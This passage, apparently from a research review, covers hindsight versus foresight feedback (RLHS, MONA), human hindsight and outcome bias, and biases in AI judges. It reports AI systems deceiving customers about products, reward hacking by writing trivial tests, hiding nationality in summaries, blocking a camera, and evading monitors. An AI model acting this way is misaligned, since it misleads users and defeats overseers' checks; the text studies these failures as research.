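In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Sets A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K, and the table didn't specify the resolution of set B ($1,010). The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that B had 8K, and she bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C, which scores 1. Set A would score 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

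The averages for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, show the same pattern:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made following its advice slightly better than buying nothing, though still far from the best possible result. The weaker simulator worked nearly as well, as the theory predicts for errors that the reply can't influence.

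These results are for *partial hindsight*, in which the customer receives limited information about the outcome. Liang and colleagues report that satisfaction and utility aligned under full hindsight, in which she learns everything relevant. Partial hindsight is more realistic but still allows deception. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both A ($950) and B ($770) had. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only A did. She bought A, which met her requirement, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that she had overpaid by $180.

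Training the Llama-3-8B model on shopping alone also modestly improved its results on other tests when the feedback came in hindsight, and modestly worsened them when it was immediate. Its average accuracy on a set of tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. A measure of how far its answers shift with the user's preferences, where lower is better, fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight feedback and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

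The human study involved 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained with hindsight. They asked questions, received pre-generated answers, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
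|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so people couldn't tell which chatbot was misleading them. The other differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each). However, nobody spent their own money, and people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot talked out of a good purchase would never have found out that it was good.

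The shopping task also suits hindsight feedback unusually well, because luck plays hardly any part in it. The chatbot had information from the start on whether set C has 8K resolution. The customer learns this from the outcome, so a rating given afterwards comes close to measuring the quality of the chatbot's decision. The experiments don't show what happens when good advice can turn out badly by chance.

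### Second thoughts in everyday use

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested the RLHF-trained models from the RLHS experiments for indifference to truth and reported further evidence that this kind of training increases it. This supports the diagnosis, but the evidence comes from the same models, and the paper did not test feedback given after the outcome as a remedy.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to see whether people change their minds after using a chatbot's answer. It asks for one rating after a conversation with a chatbot and another when the user opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those.

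Among the five qualities reported, only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence from so few people. Opening an email also doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. But a later rating can be fairer. One participant relied on a chatbot's answer when she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Her lower rating was fair because it reflected a mistake in the answer rather than bad luck.

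### MONA: rewarding a step for how promising it looks

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite proposal. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. A person who checks each step may see nothing wrong.

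Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce the first half of such a plan. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA) cuts that connection:

- **Ordinary training** favours the action with the largest reward now + expected later rewards.
- **MONA** favours the action with the largest reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a research project, but must not use the observed consequences of the action. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an action is not rewarded for influencing later states or rewards. It can still be rewarded for influencing the overseer's approval.

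They compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how much they cover. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and bad code that passed them. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
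- **Loan applications.** A model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. A Welsh teacher's finances sounded healthy, while an English teacher's identical finances needed "careful consideration". With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.
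- **Camera Dropbox.** On a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the camera task, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and the MONA agent in none. These figures come from the original project's released data, and Heath didn't repeat that training at full scale.

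In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with a simulated result. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, read the summary and made the loan decision, and its success was used as the approval. The summaries soon signalled nationality through their tone again, and the second model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback and argue that RLHS addresses only single-step hacks, which developers could tackle in other ways.

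The two sets of results are compatible. In the shop, true utility includes what the customer wants, so a better simulated outcome usually means better advice. In the loan task, the measured outcome omits the rule against using nationality, so rewarding it rewards breaking the rule. MONA doesn't solve the television problem either. A false claim about resolution takes a single step, and it raises the approval score if that score comes from the customer's rating. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this kind of flattery.

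### Luck and harms that nobody sees

In the backup example, an evaluator who compares the results of one careful run and one reckless run prefers the reckless one 98 times in 100. Liang and colleagues use a standard formula to turn such choices into rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This gives the reckless agent a reward about 3.9 higher, since ln(98/2) ≈ 3.9. More comparisons don't help, because neither a choice between two results nor a GOOD or BAD label records the size of the loss.

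A simulator could avoid this problem by showing the evaluator many possible results of each choice. The evaluator would then compare average costs of 1.1 and 2.0, and so judge the decision *ex ante*. The simulator would need to give the disaster roughly its true probability.

Real events happen only once, so selecting agents by their results can reward luck. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents on replayed real events over several weeks, includes a method that starts three agents, accepts the commitments of whichever has done best so far, and drops agents on days 2 and 7 to save money. If agents faced one risky update a day, an agent that never made backups would have an 87% chance of no losses after seven updates, so selection on early results would probably keep it. *ReLiveGym* also tries a daily memory entry that lists the agent's past commitments, how they turned out, and statistics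 such as its number of false alarms. An agent can learn from this record without being rewarded for each lucky result.

Evaluators using hindsight also can't penalise a harm they never see, like the $180 overpaid for the dishwasher. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes this as a systematic problem in assistants that decide when to offer help. Users reject poor suggestions, but when the assistant stays silent, nobody learns whether the user needed help. Rewarding accepted suggestions therefore favours offering help when it's easy to accept, and may overlook people who would have benefited. Waiting longer before asking for a rating wouldn't solve this, because the assistant never took the action whose result is missing.

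### What the overseer can't foresee

Foresight feedback works well for the backup decision if the overseer knows the risk of losing the data. An overseer who correctly puts the risk at 2% approves of making the backup in every run, so the agent can learn to make one without ever losing data. But an overseer who wrongly puts the risk at 0.5% will approve of skipping the backup, and losing the data during training won't change the reward. Someone could correct the overseer's estimate between rounds of training, but outcomes would then affect the rewards indirectly.

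The overseer doesn't need to know how to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step by the expert's standard. But the agent won't learn a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until later in the match. Rewarding the result was safe in Go because the game has an exact measure of success.

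In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The agent had to plan a few steps ahead to do well, and with the right planning distance it still did the task without cheating. Heath tried a more realistic flaw, approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most configurations were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't much reassurance.

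### When to use each

Hindsight feedback suits decisions whose results come soon, depend little on luck and include everything the rater cares about. Shopping advice mostly meets these conditions, and so does writing a short program that either works or crashes. Hindsight feedback is especially useful when the model knows much more than the rater, because an immediate rating then rewards false confidence.

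Foresight feedback suits long tasks in which an agent can influence the tests, sensors or people that will later measure its success. It also suits preventing rare disasters that an overseer understands in advance. The overseer must be able to judge each step, so each step must be too small to do unacceptable damage alone. Months-long research projects are difficult for both foresight and hindsight feedback, because the results come late and few overseers could tell which early steps will matter.

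Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance and developers could still detect most reward hacking by monitoring. They reserved it for when even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Adding the monitor's verdict to an ordinary reward can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

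## How knowing the outcome distorts human reviewers

AI developers still rely on many human judgments. Customers rate a chatbot's advice, annotators check an automated judge's verdicts, and engineers write up accidents, usually after seeing how things turned out. Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects judgment since the 1970s, mostly with stories about wars, patients and gambles. The effect appears in most experiments, but its size varies a lot, and some of it may be sensible learning from the outcome.

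### Estimating what seemed likely

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All of them then gave a probability to each of the four outcomes. Different groups read different outcomes, so three of the four were false.

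English-speaking students who read that the British had won gave a British victory an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those who didn't know the outcome. In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who weren't told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. But only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome thought it had been inevitable, giving it a probability of 100%.

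The ending students read also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, this fact scored 5.8 among students who read that the British won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkas won.

Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the outcome aside. He gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know what happened. The instruction removed less than a sixth of the effect, and even that reduction could be due to chance.

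Another 94 students guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who had read a particular ending made guesses for it that were 8.7 points higher than the guesses of those who hadn't. This task is the closest to reviewing an AI agent, because a reviewer also has to estimate what somebody else could have foreseen.

Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its odds on average. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as most accidents do. In the backup example, a factor of 3.5 would turn a risk of 0.5% into one of 1.7%. That is above the break-even risk of 1.05%, so a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the agent should have made a backup. (The least likely outcome in the experiment started at 6.3%, so this is only a guess about what happens with much smaller risks.)

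### Replications and the average effect

Replications of the "answer as if you didn't know" experiment have had conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average *d* of 0.60. (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists another failed replication of Fischhoff's work, from 2024. Its topic and the wording of its result are so close to the Brazilian preprint's that both may describe the same data.

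Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical size of the effect. *The Hindsight Bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which means that knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, which is fairly small. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than one who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

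A small average effect can still matter to a company that reviews thousands of decisions, because it pushes the verdicts in the same direction each time. Adding more reviewers won't cancel it out if they all know the outcome.

### Rating a decision when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by telling people both the odds and the outcome of a decision. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

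Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Individual students gave both versions of a case the same rating in 46% of comparisons, rated the successful version higher in 44% and rated the failed version higher in 9%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have underestimated the bias.

The largest gap came from a case in which a doctor chose between two tests that were equally good in expectation, given how serious their different errors were. The choice scored −0.07 if the later operation succeeded and −1.30 if it failed.

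Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one outcome, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8% risk, before rating the decision. A doctor's decision to operate scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

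This table shows each effect as the chance that a random person from one group gives a higher answer than a random person from the other. The conversion assumes that answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Source | What people judged | *d* | Chance that the outcome group in question scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilbault and colleagues | How likely the outcome was (average of many studies) | 0.39 | 61% |
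| Chen and colleagues | How likely it would have seemed without the outcome | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | The same, in Brazil | 0.12 | 53% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | A patient's decision to have surgery | 0.77 | 71% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | A doctor's decision to operate | 1.10 | 78% |

The last two rows compare a success with a death, while the first three mostly compare people who know an outcome with people who don't, so the table doesn't show that outcome bias is generally stronger than hindsight bias. Neither Baron and Hershey's first experiment nor the replication included a group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it is unclear how much success raised the ratings and how much death lowered them.

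Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account. Each group's average answer was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 people leaned towards "no", and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A company that wants its reviewers to rate decision quality therefore has to tell them to do so, but can't expect that instruction to be enough.

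### Medical experts and mock courts

Training doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary.

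The share of judgments that the care was appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points when the injury was permanent instead of temporary. The three doctors had a practical reason to run the test, because Cheney was working on a large project that used malpractice claims to find the causes of anaesthetic accidents, as described in APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. The project relied on independent reviewers to judge whether care was substandard. If severe injuries alone make care look worse, the project would overestimate how often poor care causes severe injuries.

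In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the same problem in a legal setting. One group of mock decision-makers reviewed evidence from an administrative hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% thought it should. Another group reviewed parallel evidence, presented as a trial held after a flood had damaged someone's property, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

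### Which results could be rational

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence, as Hedden argues, so answers that change when people know the outcome aren't enough to show that they made a mistake. The experiments differ in how well they rule out legitimate use of the outcome.

Fischhoff concedes that asking for probabilities before and after people learn the outcome doesn't rule out the possibility that they are properly learning from it. He imagines a judge who has seen four earlier wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge hears of another Gurka victory, the judge is right to raise the estimated chance of a Gurka win above 50%.

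Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome is a stricter test, because Fischhoff could compare their answers with those of people who didn't know. The students' reconstructions were wrong on average, but they could still have been reasonable. Suppose a student isn't sure whether she would have given the British a 10% or a 40% chance, thinks the two equally likely, and trusts her own estimates. Her best guess at her own answer is 25%. A British victory is four times as likely if the 40% estimate is right, so learning that the British won should raise her best guess to 34%, which is about as far as the real students moved.

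This explanation works only if she is very unsure how she would have reacted to a passage she has just read. If she were choosing between 20% and 30%, her best guess would rise by only one point. She would also have to put a lot of trust in a beginner's opinion about a war in Nepal. Learning may therefore explain part of the effect, but it's hard to believe it explains most of it.

People could learn less from the outcome in Baron and Hershey's bypass case, because they knew the odds. They could still learn a little, since the 8% is the death rate for everyone who has the operation, and a doctor who had examined this patient might have known that his risk was higher. A death would be some evidence of that. There is less to learn when the patient makes the decision, since he is less likely to have expert knowledge, but success still raised the ratings of patients' decisions by 0.48.

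The monetary gambles in their later experiments are a cleaner test, because someone choosing between gambles with stated odds has no undisclosed medical knowledge. People still rated the person's thinking as better when the gamble paid off.

The anaesthesiologists had much more reason to infer something about the care from its outcome. They read a summary, whereas the doctor under review had seen the patient. A permanent injury is some evidence that the care was worse than the summary suggests, perhaps because somebody responded slowly to an alarm. This inference misled them in the altered cases only because the researchers had invented the outcome.

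A flood is likewise evidence of how often a river floods. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average estimate of 10%. One flood should raise that estimate to 12.5%. If the precaution was worth paying for at any risk above 11%, this small, correct update would reverse the verdict. The jump from 24% to 57% therefore shows how much a verdict can depend on when people reach it, but not how much of the change was an error.

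### Why people do it

One explanation is that learning the outcome changes the knowledge people use to reconstruct their earlier views. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

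*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up an earlier finding that people's memories of their guesses also move towards the truth when they learn facts about *other* things of the same kind. For instance, someone who learns the populations of several countries might misremember her guess for a country whose population she wasn't told. The bias therefore seems to involve more than the right answer overwriting the original guess. In the earlier experiments, people who showed this bias also got better at estimating new items, so the false memories may be a side effect of useful learning.

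Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the students who read about Nepal had no earlier estimate to misremember. Fischhoff thinks people immediately fit the outcome into what they already know, and so build a story in which the facts lead to the result. He also suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome to the situation before it. Like someone solving a maze backwards, they can then miss the places where a person starting from the entrance could get lost.

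The changed relevance ratings fit the idea that people build a story around the outcome, as does the finding that students who knew an outcome gave more reasons for their answers. Neither finding proves that the story comes before the belief that the outcome was likely, since someone who already thinks a British victory was likely would give more weight to facts that favour the British.

People may also want somebody to be responsible. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, in which people judged a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. She suggested that people want to believe they can prevent accidents. This motive could well affect an incident review, but it doesn't explain why students misjudged a war from 1814, where they had no obvious reason to look for someone to blame.

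The bypass replication doesn't support it either. Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the decision-maker *more* responsible after a success than after a death (6.0 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, they found no sign that judgments of responsibility explained the outcome bias. Beliefs about what most other people would have chosen seemed to explain about 15% of it.

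It is unclear whether a bad outcome increases blame only by making the harm seem more predictable. Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, described earlier, suggest that this accounts for much of the effect. Baron and Hershey cite a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about lapses such as leaving a bed rail down. When the patient fell out of bed, the nurses rated both the probability of the fall and the nurse's responsibility higher. But among nurses who read about the same outcome, those who thought it more probable didn't assign significantly more responsibility.

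This, together with the outcome bias that appears even when the odds are known, suggests a second way that outcomes lead to blame. Baron and Hershey propose that a death draws people's attention to the risk as an argument against surgery, even if they already knew the risk. One of their gambling results supports this idea. People rated the thinking behind a choice as better when the option *not* chosen turned out badly. The result of a gamble that nobody took harms no one and gives no evidence of what the chooser knew, but it makes the arguments against that gamble more noticeable.

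### When a machine helps to decide

*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people also judge algorithmic decisions by their results. The 642 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read a story in November 2020 about a police officer who decided either to stop and search some suspicious men or to send extra officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied either on personal experience or on an algorithm.

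The officer always chose to act, and only the result varied. In the successful versions, the search turned up items that could be used in a crime, or crime at the hotspot fell by 16%. In the unsuccessful ones, the officer found nothing or crime stayed the same. Participants rated how trustworthy and how fair the decision was. On both scales, zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| | Own experience, success | Own experience, failure | Algorithm, success | Algorithm, failure |
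|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.38 |
| **Fairness** | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Success raised ratings of both trust and fairness, whether or not the officer used an algorithm. The overall effect was medium-sized for trust (*d* of about 0.57) and small for fairness (about 0.28). Hobson and colleagues found no significant difference between decisions made with and without an algorithm, though they had expected the outcome to matter more when one was used.

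People did trust the algorithm less in the hotspot story, but not in the stop-and-search story. When the story involved an algorithm, a success also increased support for police use of algorithms in general. A single lucky result could therefore help win approval for a system that will make many more decisions.

These results don't show that people were irrational. Some of the trust questions were about whether the officer had dealt with the situation effectively, and the result is relevant to that. The stories gave no accuracy rate for the officer or the algorithm, so a success was some evidence that the method worked. The result is relevant even to fairness, because finding suspicious items suggests that the officer had better grounds for the search than prejudice.

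The experiment is also weaker evidence about autonomous AI than the comparison might suggest, because a human officer made the final decision in every version and the questions were about that officer. Participants were imagining a police tool in 2020, and people who now work alongside AI agents may react differently.

The bypass case could easily be turned into a cleaner test. All participants would read that the operation kills 8% of patients and that an AI system, with no other information about this patient, chose to go ahead. One group would learn that the patient survived, another that he died, and a third would not learn the outcome. Repeating the three versions with a human doctor would show whether people judge a machine more harshly for the same bad outcome. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether success or failure changes the verdict more.

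## How knowing the outcome distorts AI evaluators

An AI judge can learn the outcome of a decision in two ways. The outcome may be in the text it reads, for instance when a trajectory ends with an error message or the prompt includes the final score. Or the model may have learned it in training, because people wrote about the outcome before the developer collected the training data. The outcome is then in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so editing the prompt won't remove it. *Parametric hindsight* is knowledge of later events that a model carries in its weights and can't simply ignore.

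### Two versions of the same question

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each test has two versions that differ only in the part meant to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the pull of a number one has just seen, a manager decides what share of a budget to spend on advertising. The second version first asks whether she intends to spend more than 87%. An experimenter can test for hindsight bias the same way, by stating the outcome in only one version.

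The models answered the two versions in separate calls, so unlike many of Baron and Hershey's students, they couldn't repeat an earlier answer from memory. Each bias had 1,000 tests, spread over 200 management scenarios. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a shift from 10% to 20% counts as much as a shift from 40% to 80%.

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. However, their percentage scale moves in steps of ten points, which is too coarse for rare accidents. In the backup example, a judge that raised its risk estimate from 0.5% to 1.7% would reverse its verdict, but it would probably answer 0% both times on this scale.

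These results may also be out of date. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. Not counting changes due to chance, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 by GPT-4o, and at most 6 by any of the newer models. But rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts by the newer models, compared with 17 and 30 by the older ones. Since one bias almost disappeared while another persisted, hindsight bias needs testing again in the models that companies now use as judges.

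### Bad reasoning with the right answer

A judge can easily miss a silent fault if it takes a correct result as proof that the steps were sound. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call this *fallacy oversight* and include it among the 12 biases in CALM, their set of tests for AI judges. For each of 500 mathematics and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. It then rewrote an answer so that the reasoning made no sense but the conclusion stayed the same.

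Ye and colleagues report robustness rates between 0.917 and 0.985 for their six judges, the highest in any of their nine tests of this type. But they define robustness as giving the same verdict before and after the change. If the change breaks the better answer's reasoning, a judge *should* change its verdict, so it isn't clear from the definition that a high rate is good.

Lukassen and colleagues removed this ambiguity when they reused the test in October 2026. They introduced flaws into the better answer's reasoning and counted a changed verdict as correct. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge's verdict changed on an identical prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its verdict in about 8% of the cases where it should have changed it, and changed about 1% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives about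 7 overlooked flaws per 100 cases.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100, beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, which overlooked between 1 and 12 flaws per 100. JEV, the model that scored the household tasks described earlier, overlooked 2.

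Most of these figures are low, but the test is very easy. GPT-4-Turbo was told to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible. One of its answers works out the price of a magazine using unicorn horns, subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale, and correctly concludes that a pen costs $1. The fault is much harder to spot when a support agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility. The judge in CALM also sees a sound answer beside the broken one, whereas a reviewer of an agent usually has only one trajectory. A judge that misses 10% of the faults in this test will probably miss a larger share of realistic ones.

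It's also unclear whether the correct answer is what misleads the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that fallacy oversight is a judgment error rather than a bias, because the judge may just lack the knowledge or reasoning ability to spot the fallacy. They reserve "bias" for verdicts that change with something irrelevant, such as length or tone.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by attaching the same bad reasoning to a right answer and a wrong one, and asking the judge only about the reasoning. If the judge misses the fault equally often in both cases, it is poor at finding faults, but if it misses the fault more often when the answer is right, the answer is affecting its judgment of the reasoning. CALM can't show this because the answer is always right.

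### Changing only the outcome

A direct test of outcome bias would give an AI judge three versions of the same record of an agent skipping a backup, and compare the scores. One version would end with a sentence reporting success, one with a sentence reporting data loss, and one without any outcome. The record should state the 2% risk, as in the bypass case, so that the judge learns nothing new about the odds from the outcome.

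The work of Lukassen and colleagues suggests two precautions. The version without an outcome needs a neutral sentence in its place, because adding any sentence can change a verdict. A neutral note that one of the assistants is a software engineer changed about 4 verdicts per 100 for a typical decision model. The wording should also be unemotional, because a sentence about a "catastrophic" loss might affect the verdict through its tone, regardless of the loss. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

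In their own tests, the closest thing to a reported outcome is a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse answer. Adding it changed 20 more of every 100 JEV verdicts than chance would, but only 1 to 6 more for the five language models from 2026. The increase was 26 and 27 for two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. If reported outcomes have a similar effect, its size could depend heavily on how a developer turned the language model into a judge.

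Comparing verdicts alone would miss part of the effect. In the tests of order, tone, citations and majority opinion, a typical decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. A developer who uses the probability as a training reward would pass that shift on to the agent.

### Measuring what a model remembers

Hiding the outcome from the text doesn't help if the model already learned it in training. To test for this, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. The prompt contained no news or prices, so a confident answer had to come from training.

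Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Gao and colleagues define *lookahead propensity*, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model picks a direction, and one near 0 means it answers "unknown". On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If a researcher then showed it the headline about the loan and asked for a forecast, the researcher couldn't tell whether a good answer came from reasoning or from memory.

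Average LAP was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero in the following year. This is good evidence that LAP measures memory, but a high value doesn't mean that the memory is correct. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) adapted the measure by asking each question 20 times and counting the answers. The small model Llama 3.1 8B named a direction in 95% of its answers about the period before its cutoff, but was right for only half the months, no better than guessing.

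Gao and colleagues also tested whether memory affects forecasts that a model makes from a news headline. They fitted

next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP)

*d* is positive if the forecasts predict returns better for events the model remembers. It was positive in the test, where a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. For 2024, after the training data ended, *d* was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same test would work for a judge of decisions. If the judge's scores follow the results more closely for events it remembers than for similar events it doesn't, it is probably using the results.

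### What a date does to an answer

Jia tested 15 models from seven companies on monthly data about the US economy from 2005 to mid-2026. Each snapshot contained only figures published by that month, before any later revision. The model wrote eight short hypotheses about the stock market and said which direction each one pointed. It received every snapshot in four versions:

- **Revealed:** the data, the date and some context from the time.
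- **Date only:** the data and the date, without the context that could also give the date away.
- **Masked:** the data alone.
- **False date:** the real data with a date five and a half years off.

Jia then compared 11 crisis months, from the financial crisis of 2008–09, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022, with 36 months from three calm years. The *gap* is the share of hypotheses predicting a fall in the crisis months minus the share in the calm months. The main metric is

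date effect = gap with the date only − gap with neither date nor context

Suppose a model predicts a fall in 70% of its hypotheses for the crisis months and 40% for the calm ones when it sees the date. Without the date, the shares are 50% and 40%. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the date effect is 20 points, although the economic data are identical. (These numbers are invented.)

For the false dates, Jia calculated the gap twice from the same answers, once sorting the months by the false label and once by the true date. If the first gap is larger, the model followed the label more than the data. The difference between the two gaps is the false-date effect in the table, which shows the six models from 2026 and an older one for comparison.

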